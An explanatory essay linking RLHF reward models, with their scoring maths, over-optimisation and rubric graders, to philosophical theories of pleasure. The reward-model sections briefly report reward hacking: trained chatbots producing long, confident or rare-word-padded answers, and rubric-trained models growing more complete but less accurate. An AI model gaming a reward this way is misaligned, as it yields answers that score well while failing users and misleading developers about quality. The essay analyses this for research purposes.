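# Theories of Pleasure and What a Reward Model Should Measure

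## What a reward model is and why theories of pleasure bear on it

A reward model is a computer program that gives a numerical score for the quality of an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train the program on judgments of earlier answers, made by people or other AI systems, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text-predicting model into ChatGPT.

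Theories of pleasure are philosophers' attempts to explain what makes an experience pleasant, that is, what eating a ripe peach, winning a game of chess and taking a warm bath have in common for the person enjoying them. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure consists in how good something feels to people or how favourably they regard it, and developers have to decide which of these a reward model's score should measure.

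### Reward signals and labels

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number called the reward signal. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In older applications, engineers wrote the rule for the number themselves. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The program receives one point for every time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track.

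Nobody can write such a rule for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in February 2025. A reader may well prefer one of them, but there is no correct answer to check them against. So developers collect labels. A label is one recorded response to an output, such as a choice between two answers, a rating out of five or a thumbs-up. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (the user's question or instruction), and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise choices. AI models can also produce labels. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but tend to repeat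 the same mistakes.

### From choices to scores

The reward model extends the labels to answers that nobody has labelled. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and answer taken together. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

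Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. If 75% of evaluators choose answer A, setting the left side to 0.75 gives exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Training finds this gap by minimizing a penalty. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. With three choices for A to every one for B, the average penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.80 if the gap is 3, and 0.56, the lowest possible, if the gap is ln 3. The overconfident gap of 3 has a higher average penalty than equal scores because the penalty is very large for the quarter of evaluators who chose B.

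The gap of 1.1 doesn't show why the evaluators chose A. The three quarters who chose it may have enjoyed reading it more, found it duller but more accurate, or picked it because it was longer and length looks like effort. Each of these reasons would produce the same labels and therefore the same gap.

The score also omits things that matter for measuring anything like pleasure. Predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. No score therefore marks the point where answers turn from good to bad, whereas people ordinarily think of pleasure as passing through a neutral point into displeasure. The training labels also mostly omit strength of preference. An annotator who rates two answers 5 and 2 usually contributes the same label, "first answer chosen", as one who rates them 4 and 3. Lambert reports that Meta added a term for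 strength of preference when it trained its Llama 2 models but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. In the standard setup, a large gap between scores therefore reflects agreement among annotators, so a weak preference that nearly everyone shares will produce a larger gap than a strong preference held by three people in four.

### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers draw a prompt from a collection, let the chatbot write an answer, score the answer and adjust the chatbot's parameters, and they repeat this many thousands of times. What the algorithm maximises is the average score minus a penalty:

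average of r(prompt, answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

Engineers measure the distance with KL divergence, which grows as the chatbot's probabilities for its own answers move away from those of the model before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to that earlier model.

Developers need the penalty because the score is only an estimate of the target, which is what the reward is meant to measure. Training searches for high-scoring answers, and some of the highest scores go to answers for which the estimate is badly wrong. Over-optimisation is training so hard on an imperfect reward that the score rises while the target stalls or falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated because they happen to raise the score. Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a system memorises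 its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot's scores rise on new prompts as well as old.

Researchers at Anthropic showed the pattern in 2022 by splitting a set of preference labels in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a chatbot against one model and tracked its scores on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can only detect quirks peculiar to one reward model. Both halves came from the same pool of labels, so a flaw in the labels themselves would raise both scores together.

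### Feeling or judgement

When a developer calls an answer "good" because it scores well, the score could estimate either how good the outcome feels to the people it affects or what evaluators think of it. The two often agree, so the difference is easy to overlook. They disagree when a frank comment on a business plan stings but the owner is glad to have had it, or when someone enjoys an evening of scrolling but thinks poorly of it.

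Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience pleasant. Felt-quality theories hold that it is the way the experience feels, while attitude theories hold that it is the person's favouring the experience, for example by wanting it for its own sake. A developer can't decide what to build from either theory alone, because neither establishes whether pleasure should be promoted. But each theory has implications for what a person is reporting when she says she liked an answer, and so for how that report can be wrong.

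Reward models descend from both ideas. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace one line back to Jeremy Bentham, whose hedonic calculus weighed pleasures against pains, and another through economists' utility theory, which represents a consistent set of preferences by numbers. The word "reward" came from experiments on animal behaviour. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited from these fields the assumptions that preferences exist and can be measured, although some behavioural economists doubt even that they exist. They add that reinforcement learning was developed for fixed rewards, while people's preferences change over time.

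The question here is what a reward should measure in people, not whether AI systems feel pleasure. It doesn't assume that a trained system pursues its reward, since the reward shapes behaviour during training and the system may end up aiming at something else, or at nothing.

### Three kinds of error

A score can mislead in more than one way. Suppose a meal-planning app suggests a dinner each evening and asks for a star rating afterwards. Its designers want the score to measure how much the diner enjoyed the meal.

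The diner finds the stew bland but gives it five stars because her son cooked it and is looking over her shoulder. This is elicitation error, a gap between the label and the target it is supposed to measure. The app's reward model, trained mostly on ratings from people who love chilli, then predicts five stars for a curry she would give two. This is fitting error, a gap between the reward model's prediction and the labels people would give. Perfect measurement would not remove target error, a gap between the target and what is worth promoting. Even if the ratings matched her enjoyment exactly and the predictions matched the ratings, the app could settle on fried chicken six nights a week, which she would enjoy every time and which would slowly ruin her health.

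Each kind of error has a different remedy. More labels and a larger reward model reduce fitting error. Asking people for their ratings in private, or the next morning, may reduce elicitation error. Fixing target error requires choosing a different target. Engineers seem to have given most of their attention to fitting error. Lambert's list of possible sources of failure includes reward models that cannot represent people's preferences and reward models that overfit their data, both forms of fitting error. Lambert considers it an open question which sources of error cause which of the failures seen in chatbots.

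A developer also cannot classify a failure without first deciding what the score is for. If the app's designers had wanted the diner's considered view of her diet, five stars for the sixth fried chicken of the week would count as elicitation error, because the label would record her enjoyment instead of her judgement.

### Learned reward models in 2026

Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. When a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code, developers generally prefer the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, explains that a checking program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and has fewer flaws that training can exploit. The book also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026)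 describes the same trade-off: preference-based reward models apply broadly but are opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but apply to a narrow range of tasks.

Rubrics cover some of the cases in between. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share that the answer meets. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to plan a museum exhibit. It requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count. It also requires the answer to convey a sense of intrigue and mystery, which is close to a criterion about how the reader should feel.

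Developers combine these sources in different ways:

| Model | Reward where answers are hard to check |
|---|---|
| *GLM-5* (2026) | A blend of rules, trained reward models, and language models that produce evaluations |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) | A language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference, trained on preference pairs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | Rubric-guided data and a language model that acts as both writer and judge, with few human labels |

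DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest break with the older method. According to its technical report, the developers dropped the conventional single-score reward model entirely. The system still uses a trained model as a judge and turns its verdicts into rewards, so we still need to ask what those verdicts measure. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training of several production systems, though the public documentation is often incomplete.

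Over-optimisation can still happen with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to apply the rubrics, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of three leading models. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. This problem is close to fitting error, and a better grader reduces it.

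Even after training with the strong grader, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed overall quality without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. If we treat the rubric as the target, this looks like target error. The evidence is limited because all the judges were language models, though Mahmoud and colleagues report that the three in their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

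*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an answer automatically does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. *GLM-5* describes training for "emotional intelligence" alongside correctness, meaning answers that are empathetic, insightful and natural in style. An answer can score highly for empathy because it leaves the user feeling better or because a grader recognises the conventions of sympathetic writing, and a single score does not show which.

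## Felt-quality theories of pleasure

A score can measure how much better an answer leaves someone feeling only if there is something in that person's experience to measure. Felt-quality theorists think that pleasantness is part of how an experience feels. This seems to fit common sense. Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, describes someone walking along a suburban street who smells jasmine from a garden. The smell seems pleasant before the walker has had time to form any attitude towards it.

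### The definition and its versions

Pallies, in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, minimally defines felt-quality theories as claiming that there is a set of felt qualities such that, necessarily, an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of them. A felt quality is the property of feeling a certain way. Eating chocolate, for instance, feels sweet, rich and creamy. On these theories, if your experience of chocolate is a pleasure, then any experience that feels exactly like it is also a pleasure, whoever has it.

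The definition doesn't specify which felt qualities belong to the set or what they have in common. It even covers some accounts that treat pleasure as a way of representing value.

In the simplest version, the set contains one quality, so pleasure is a single uniform sensation that chocolate, chess and warm baths all cause. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, attributes this view to the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore and denies that any such feeling exists. Pallies says only that Moore may have held the view, and adds that no contemporary philosopher does.

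Bramble's own theory allows pleasures to feel very different overall, but each must contain the same distinctive pleasant feeling. Causing that feeling isn't enough. If it were, eating a peach could count as pleasant because it produced the feeling some time later, and future events would determine which past experiences were pleasant.

Other philosophers doubt that pleasantness is a separate ingredient of experience. They describe it as a hedonic tone, a quality that other qualities of experience can have, much as green and red can both be vivid without containing an extra patch of vividness. Shelly Kagan compares hedonic tone to volume, because a listener can rank a symphony, falling rain and birdsong by loudness even though they sound very different. Roger Crisp compares it to colour. Red and blue look nothing like each other but are both colours, and listening to Bach and drinking a beer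 similarly both feel good. Aaron Smuts says that pleasures feel good and suspects that no further analysis is possible.

Bramble finds the comparisons of pleasure to colour and volume unhelpful. Experiences of colour resemble one another because they are all visual, whereas pleasures occur in every sense and in the emotions. A tune can no longer be heard once its volume is turned down to nothing, but someone who grows bored in a park can lose all the pleasure of sitting there and still have the experience of sitting there.

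A two-sided scale better explains the case of the bored park-goer. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. On this view, the park-goer's experience has moved to the middle of the scale but hasn't disappeared. Moen doesn't insist that every experience has a place on the scale, partly because it is unclear how an experience in the middle would differ from one that isn't on the scale.

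Moen contrasts this view with one he finds in Jeremy Bentham, on which sensations are neutral in themselves and move the needle on a kind of internal gauge. A single gauge would not easily explain how someone who eats a chocolate bar while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, in different places. If pleasantness is a dimension of each experience, the taste and the pinch can have different positions on it.

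### Sunbathing and cold beer

Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a quiet beach with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day. They don't seem to feel at all alike. Philosophers call the resulting argument the heterogeneity objection:

1. If pleasures are pleasures because of how they feel, they all feel alike in some respect.
2. If they all felt alike in some respect, we could find the likeness by attending to our experiences.
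3. We cannot find it.

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and found none, and many later philosophers have agreed. If they are right, how an experience feels is not what makes it a pleasure.

Some defenders reply that they can find the likeness. Moen thinks that eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story feel alike in some way, sharing "perhaps a certain kind of positive buzz". Crisp suggests that the sceptics have been looking for something like a tingle or a sweetness and have overlooked the fact that all these experiences feel good. These reports are hard to assess because other careful people look inward and find no likeness. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, concludes only that there is no clear introspective or scientific evidence that pleasures lack a shared quality. This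 makes the objection inconclusive but gives us no reason to believe that the quality exists.

Bramble tries to explain why we would fail to notice the pleasant feeling even if it were there. If you enjoy Bach and your neighbour doesn't, the feeling would permeate your experience in faint instances, each almost imperceptible by itself. Sunbathing and drinking beer would seem unalike because these instances would occur in different patterns. Bramble suggests that orgasm gives some idea of the same feeling in one large dose.

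Broi (2023), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, considers this explanation arbitrary because it requires faint feelings in places that are hard to attend to, and only the theory gives us reason to believe they exist. It is also puzzling that feelings we can't pick out could add up to an obviously pleasant experience.

A simpler reply is that an experience can have a component we can't isolate. Broi's example is the flavour of a strawberry, which combines taste and smell. We can't separate the two by introspection, and people who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to notice first that they can no longer taste flavours. Similarly, many untrained listeners can't pick out the notes in a chord. In a conference talk, Cheong (2026) argued that the heterogeneity objection gets most of its force from an "isolatability requirement", the assumption that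 if a felt quality makes experiences pleasant, we must be able to isolate it. Cheong thinks this assumption treats the quality too much like a sensation, and that both distinctive-feeling and hedonic-tone theorists can reject it.

This reply seems better than Bramble's because it doesn't need to say where in an experience the unnoticed pleasant feeling is. But we have evidence from outside introspection that smell contributes to flavour, such as what happens when people lose their sense of smell. Felt-quality theorists need comparable evidence for a shared quality of pleasure. Alwood points out a further problem. Doubts about introspection may weaken the heterogeneity objection, but introspection is also a main source of support for felt-quality theories. If we can't trust it about sunbathing and beer, then how pleasant the jasmine seems in itself is weaker evidence for those theories.

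Labukt also replies that pleasures need not all feel alike. There could be several hedonic tones, perhaps one in physical comfort and another in amusement. Many everyday pleasures would presumably mix these tones, which would help explain why the tones are so hard to tell apart. The minimal definition permits this, since the set can have many members, but a defender still has to explain why these tones belong in the set and other felt qualities do not. Labukt's answer is that pleasant states are all good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants them. Anyone who thinks pleasures are good only because people want them must therefore reject this version.

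Changes in taste raise a related difficulty. Coffee tends to taste bad to children and good to adults, although its flavour seems to stay the same. If pleasantness is a matter of how an experience feels, it should not change while the flavour stays the same. Moen answers that the same flavour can occupy different positions on the scale from pain to pleasure, so the adult's experience as a whole feels different from the child's even though the bitterness is the same.

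### Why two feelings would be opposites

Pleasure also seems to have an opposite. Philosophers often call it pain, but "displeasure" is more accurate, because nausea, itching and vertigo are unpleasant without being painful. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that felt-quality theorists can't explain this opposition. On their view, pleasure and displeasure are both matters of felt quality, but felt qualities don't generally come in opposites. Middle C on a piano, for example, is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo, so it is unclear why the feel of a massage should be the opposite of the feel of a headache. Attitude theorists can easily explain the opposition, since wanting something to happen is the opposite of wanting it not to happen.

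Moen's two-sided dimension answers this fairly well. Moen describes someone eating plain bread who enjoys the first four slices, feels neutral about the next two and finds any more unpleasant. Pleasure and displeasure, like hot and cold, are opposite directions from a neutral point. Heathwood's musical example even supports this view, since high and low are opposites because pitch is a dimension, though two arbitrary notes are not.

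Bramble can't use this answer as easily, because the distinctive feeling theory includes a pleasant feeling and an unpleasant feeling, and saying that experiences contain them doesn't explain why the two are opposites. Labukt's pluralist might appeal to value instead, because good and bad are opposites even if the feelings themselves are not.

### Indifference to a pleasant feeling

The normativity objection concerns why pleasure is good for people. It has four premises:

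1. Pleasure necessarily makes the person who has it better off, at least in one respect.
2. If a felt-quality theory is true, any experience that feels exactly like your enjoyable chocolate is a pleasure.
3. Someone could have an experience with exactly that feel and be completely indifferent to it.
4. An experience to which someone is completely indifferent does not make that person better off.

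Together, these premises imply that felt-quality theories are false. William Alston, an early proponent of the argument, asked why it should be a necessary truth that some unanalysable quality is worth seeking. David Sobel compares the felt-quality theorist to someone who insists that chocolate is an intrinsically more valuable flavour than strawberry.

J. N. Findlay raised a similar worry about motivation. If pleasure were a quality like loudness or sweetness, it would be an accident that we all seek it. A species that was indifferent to its own pleasures and craved only experiences of yellow would then be different from us but not especially odd, yet most people would find it very odd.

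Bramble adopts a reply from Irwin Goldstein, who argued that we are drawn to pleasure because we recognise that it is worth having. On this view, the yellow-loving species is odd because its members fail to see or care about something obviously good. The reply also makes sense of an ascetic who knows that a warm bath on a cold day would be very pleasant but doesn't want one because he believes such pleasures are worthless. However, it risks making ordinary motivation too intellectual. People seem to want a massage because they expect it to be pleasant, without first judging that it would be valuable.

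Bramble also rejects the premise that indifference removes a feeling's value, using an example from Daniel Haybron. You have lived for a long time with a whining refrigerator and no longer notice the noise. When the compressor stops one day, you notice the silence, then a headache, and you realise how obnoxious the noise had been. If the noise was making your experience worse all along, a feeling can be bad for someone who has no attitude towards it, and presumably a pleasant feeling can be good in the same way. Attitude theorists dispute such cases, and Bramble defends them in *Unknown pleasures* (2019). The cases are open to other readings. For example, the silence may have been pleasant by contrast, which would not show that the noise felt bad a minute earlier.

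Bramble thinks there is no explanation, and no need for one, of why the pleasant feeling is good and the smell of jasmine, taken alone, is not. Explanations of value do have to stop somewhere, but critics such as Alston and Heathwood doubt that a bare feeling is a sensible place to stop, so this is unlikely to persuade them.

A felt-quality theorist could instead give up the premise that pleasure necessarily benefits people, which Pallies describes as plausible but not uncontroversial. Labukt notes that someone who believes in a single hedonic tone could say that the tone makes an experience pleasant while the person's desires determine whether the pleasure is valuable. Truth might work similarly, since our desires may determine whether a claim's truth has any value even though they don't make the claim true. If the value of pleasure does depend on desires, a reward that measured pleasure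 perfectly could still be subject to target error.

### One scale or several

Designers who want a reward to measure felt pleasure need to know whether there is one quantity to measure. They will often have to weigh one feeling against another, such as when a feature delights people briefly and then irritates them for an hour. More generally, Heathwood points out that maximising the balance of pleasure over pain requires facts about how the two compare, such as that today's pleasure is as pleasurable as yesterday's pain was painful.

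Moen argues that we can compare pleasures and pains if they all lie on one dimension, since each then has more or less of the same thing. People do ordinarily make such comparisons. They say that eating bread is less pleasurable than eating cookies and more pleasurable than eating flour, and patients can usually rate their pain on a questionnaire. But this is not a reason to prefer felt-quality theories, because Heathwood can also compare pleasures and pains, by the strength of desires and aversions.

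A designer also needs more than an ordering. Geologists can rank minerals by which scratches which without knowing whether one is twice as hard as another. To add up the pleasure in an evening, we would need to know how far apart the experiences are and where zero is, which the usual reward model's scores do not show. We would also need a rule for combining simultaneous feelings, such as the chocolate and the pinched finger, into one number.

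If Labukt's pluralism is correct, there may be no common unit of pleasure. To produce a single score, the designer would then have to decide how to weigh, for example, comfort against amusement. Pluralism also affects what the designer might want to maximise. Labukt observes that if there is only one kind of pleasure and nothing else has value, eighty years of enjoying a warm bath are as good as eighty years with the same amount of enjoyment from many activities. A pluralist can at least consider valuing variety.

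Comparisons between people are harder still. Felt-quality theories imply that there can be a fact about whether your pleasure is more intense than mine, because the same felt quality can occur in both of us, but they don't tell us how to find out. Suppose two flatmates rate a comedy and a documentary out of ten. Ana gives the comedy 6 and the documentary 5, while Ben gives them 3 and 9. The documentary has the higher average, 7 to 4.5. But Ana may rarely stray from the middle of a scale. If one of her points covers as much feeling as six of Ben's, the films are tied, and if it covers more, the comedy should win.

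A developer can avoid this problem by asking each of them only to choose a film, but this gives Ana and Ben one vote each, which treats their preferences as equally strong without evidence that they are.

### Trusting what people report

Even with a single scale, the labels would depend on how well people know their own feelings. Broi argues that introspection is poor at revealing the structure of pleasure, such as whether it is an ingredient of experience or a dimension of it. But we do have some introspective access to whether an experience is pleasant and whether it is more pleasant than another, or we could never know these things. A reward model needs only these judgments of pleasantness, which people can make without knowing pleasure's structure, just as an untrained listener can tell which of two chords is louder without being able to name their notes.

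Haybron and Eric Schwitzgebel are more pessimistic. Both think people can be wrong about whether their current experience is pleasant at all, which is what a rating is supposed to record. Schwitzgebel describes a husband washing the dishes who sincerely denies being angry, even after reflection, while his wife can see from his face that he is. Haybron suggests that a tense person often discovers the tension only during a massage.

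Asking people about their pleasure may also interfere with the feeling, or at least with their awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cites research on brain activity that decreases during demanding tasks and may include the brain's representation of how we currently feel. Concentrating hard on a pleasure to report it accurately could therefore make it harder to detect. Reports made afterwards rely on memory, and Smuts points out that our memory of eating a peach or a potato crisp is much fainter than the experience itself.

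These errors probably don't cancel out. The examples suggest that people notice sudden changes and miss feelings that are faint, constant or slow to build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, background mood and small departures from it matter most to how good a person's life feels overall. People rating an app would then tend to report their amusement at a funny animation and miss the slight tension that the layout causes in everyone. Collecting more ratings would not help, because people who had grown used to the layout would all leave out the same feeling. This would be elicitation error, and a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce it.

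The value of better questions depends on why people miss a feeling. Broi complains that discussions of Haybron's refrigerator example fail to distinguish several kinds of unawareness. Someone might have an unpleasant feeling that is available to memory and reasoning but never have formed the belief that they have it. A well-chosen question could help them notice it. If the feeling is not available to memory or reasoning, no question will retrieve it.

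Felt-quality theorists who want to guide measurement therefore have a reason to avoid Bramble's defence. The harder the pleasant feeling is to notice, the less the heterogeneity objection matters, but also the less we can learn by asking people about the feeling. Cheong's reply avoids this problem, because people could be unable to isolate a quality and still be good at judging how much of it there is.

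The refrigerator's owner in Haybron's example noticed the noise when it stopped. Similarly, a designer who suspects that a feature steadily irritates people could remove it for a day and then ask them how they feel. Their answers would be hard to interpret, because they might partly be reporting the pleasure of relief.

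## Attitude theories of pleasure

The sunbather and the beer drinker may have no feeling in common, but both favour what they are feeling. Attitude theorists think this is what makes the two experiences pleasant. Their approach can also explain differences in taste. Heathwood loves vindaloo, while his mother finds it painful. If an attitude theory is true, the same burning sensation could be a pleasure for him but not for her.

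### The definition and its versions

In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies gives a minimal definition of attitude theories to match the one for felt-quality theories. Attitude theories hold that there is a set of attitudes such that, necessarily, an experience is a pleasure for a person if and only if that person has one of those attitudes towards it. Attitude theorists disagree about which attitudes belong to the set.

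Henry Sidgwick found no feeling common to all pleasures, so he proposed that a pleasure is a feeling that intelligent beings, when they have it, apprehend at least implicitly as desirable. Heathwood treats this as a different kind of theory because it explains pleasure by desirability rather than desire. The two can differ, as when a smoker wants the feeling of a cigarette but thinks it isn't worth having.

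Fred Feldman starts from the attitude of being pleased about something, such as the fact that your team has won. On this view, a sensory pleasure consists of a sensation and the person's being pleased to feel it. In *Reply to Elinor Mason and Alastair Norcross* (2007), Feldman adds that the attitude doesn't intrinsically involve any particular feelings. For example, Heathwood reports being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series while having no pleasant sensations.

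Critics think Feldman has left out what is good about pleasure. In *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism*, Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025) quote Daniel Haybron's complaint that such a theory would "take the fun out of pleasure". They also cite an example from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in which someone is pleased to read that bed nets have saved children from malaria but feels no warm glow. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't see how this belief, without any good feeling, would add to that person's happiness.

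In 1984 Derek Parfit wrote that we want all pleasures when we experience them, and that they are greater the more we want them. By 2011 he appealed instead to "hedonic liking", an attitude that he didn't reduce to any other. Broi (2026) explains in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* that, on this later view, a pleasure is a composite of the liking and the thing liked. Wanting that composite is a further attitude, which a person enjoying something may not have.

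The most popular attitude theories explain pleasure in terms of desire. Richard Brandt suggested that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. Heathwood rejects this because someone passing a garden can enjoy the scent of flowers without wanting to linger. The difference would matter to an app designer because Brandt's theory implies that users who want to keep scrolling are enjoying it, whereas Heathwood's does not.

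### Heathwood's definition

Heathwood's definition covers sensory pleasures, such as tastes, smells and the pressure of a massage. A sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if the person feeling it desires, at that moment, that it be occurring. The desire must be intrinsic and directly about that particular sensation. An unpleasant sensation is one that the person desires, in the same way, not to be occurring.

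In Heathwood's theory, "desire" means only favouring something. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg object that neuroscientists have found separate brain mechanisms for wanting and for pleasure. This may be less of a problem for the theory than it seems, because favouring a sensation you already have is different from being driven to obtain it.

Some philosophers doubt that we can desire what we already have, and Thomas Aquinas thought it impossible. Heathwood answers with the example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain. A neighbour assumes he would rather have it in the garage, but he wants it where it is because the rain will wash it. Anyone who still objects to the word "want" can use another word for the same attitude.

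The desire has to be intrinsic because people sometimes want painful sensations for the sake of something else. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting pleasant. By contrast, someone who orders a beer to drink it, and drinks it to taste it, may have no further reason for wanting the taste.

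The timing matters because getting what we desire can disappoint us. Heathwood imagines wanting to taste a sugary breakfast cereal he loved as a child, then finding it far too sweet. He wanted the taste for its own sake until he got it, but tasting it wasn't a pleasure. In a pleasant surprise, by contrast, the person favours a sensation she had no earlier wish to feel.

Even a simultaneous desire isn't enough. Suppose a woman wishes she were smelling roses, not realising that she already is. She wants a smell of that kind, but she doesn't favour the one she has, because she hasn't noticed it. Requiring her also to believe that she is smelling roses wouldn't solve the problem, since she might believe it for some unrelated reason. Heathwood therefore requires a *de re* desire, one about this very sensation, and thinks that people can have such a desire only if they are directly acquainted with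 the sensation.

### Wanting a massage because it is pleasant

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether we want a massage because it is pleasant, or whether it is pleasant because we want it. Attitude theorists have to give the second answer, though the first seems more natural. Stuart Rachels raises a similar problem for displeasure. People want an unpleasant feeling to end because it is unpleasant, but on a desire theory this seems to mean that they want it to end because they want it to end.

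Heathwood replies by separating two desires. Before a massage, you want one because you expect it to be pleasant. If Heathwood is right, this means you expect to want the sensations when they come, which is not circular. During the massage, you also want the sensations you are having. Here Heathwood accepts the less natural answer, that they are pleasant because you want them.

He thinks the drawback is small. Someone who believes that God's approval makes acts right must accept that a brutal assault would have been permissible if God had approved of it, which is hard to believe. A desire theorist only has to accept that if Zoe had not wanted to be tasting her peach, the taste would not have been pleasant.

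The claim about Zoe is easy to accept, but it gives the theory little support. A felt-quality theorist could accept it too, reasoning that Zoe would have wanted the taste if it had been pleasant. Both sides expect pleasure and desire to go together in ordinary cases, so we can't tell from those cases which explains the other.

### Desire and pleasure apart

Cases where desire and pleasure come apart would be better evidence. Pallies calls the problem that they raise the Separateness challenge.

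Feldman imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness. He eventually loses interest in the research but keeps spinning, partly because he has come to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the feeling may still not be pleasant. Heathwood answers that someone attracted to a feeling for its own sake likes it, and that to like a feeling is to find it pleasant. It sounds odd to say that the scientist finds his dizziness pleasant, because few of us could want dizziness in this way. But Heathwood's mother would be wrong to conclude from her dislike of vindaloo that nobody enjoys it, and we could be making the same mistake about the scientist.

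L. W. Sumner describes someone who wants to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting. Heathwood replies that this person has given a reason for the desire, so it isn't intrinsic. If the sensation stopped being interesting, the desire would disappear. Aaron Smuts describes wanting the sadness of a crushing episode of *Scenes from a Marriage*. Heathwood could presumably reply that Smuts really wanted a powerful work of art.

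This reply relies on the test that a desire is probably not intrinsic if the person can give a reason for it. But people also say they want the taste of beer because it is pleasant. Heathwood doesn't count this as a relevant reason because he considers it circular. But it is circular only if being pleasant consists in being wanted, which his opponents deny. The reply therefore shows that the theory can accommodate Sumner's example, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

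Good moods may be pleasures that lack the attitude these theories require, because attitudes are always about something, whereas a person can be cheerful without being cheerful about anything in particular. Some philosophers answer that a mood has a very general object. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg argue that this answer fails for the bliss some meditators report in states that otherwise seem to have no content. An attitude theorist might say that the meditator favours the feeling of bliss itself, but then someone who isn't thinking about anything would have to be able to favour a feeling.

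### Unnoticed pleasures

Haybron's refrigerator owner, who noticed the noise only when it stopped, may have had an unpleasant experience without any attitude towards it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a similar case involving pleasure. A patient who had never thought much about his sense of smell lost it after a head injury, and found that his world had become "radically poorer". Bramble argues that people like this have pleasures and displeasures they are unaware of, and that nobody can have an attitude towards a sensation without being aware of it. Heathwood's definition seems especially vulnerable to this argument because it requires direct acquaintance with the sensation.

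*Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure* (Heathwood 2018) accepts that these pleasures and displeasures exist but distinguishes two ways of being unaware of them. If you are weakly unaware of a sensation, you don't confidently believe that you have it, perhaps even when you consider the question, but you would normally notice if it stopped. If you are strongly unaware of it, you wouldn't notice it stopping. The refrigerator's owner and Sacks's patient were only weakly unaware, and Heathwood sees no reason why people can't have attitudes towards sensations they are weakly unaware of. He adds that if the noise was spoiling the owner's experience, it must have been bothering him, and being bothered by something means having an attitude towards it.

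In *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, Fanciullo agrees with Bramble that it isn't clear the noise was bothering someone who hadn't noticed it. Fanciullo argues that insisting the noise was bothering them at most restates Heathwood's view. Bramble also objects that we may be getting slight pleasures from hundreds or thousands of colours, shapes and other features of our surroundings at any moment, and finds it incredible that we unconsciously favour each one. In *Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure and De Re Desires*, Ventham (2021) considers the debate a stalemate and defends attitude theories by arguing that some desires about particular sensations could be unconscious and even unknowable.

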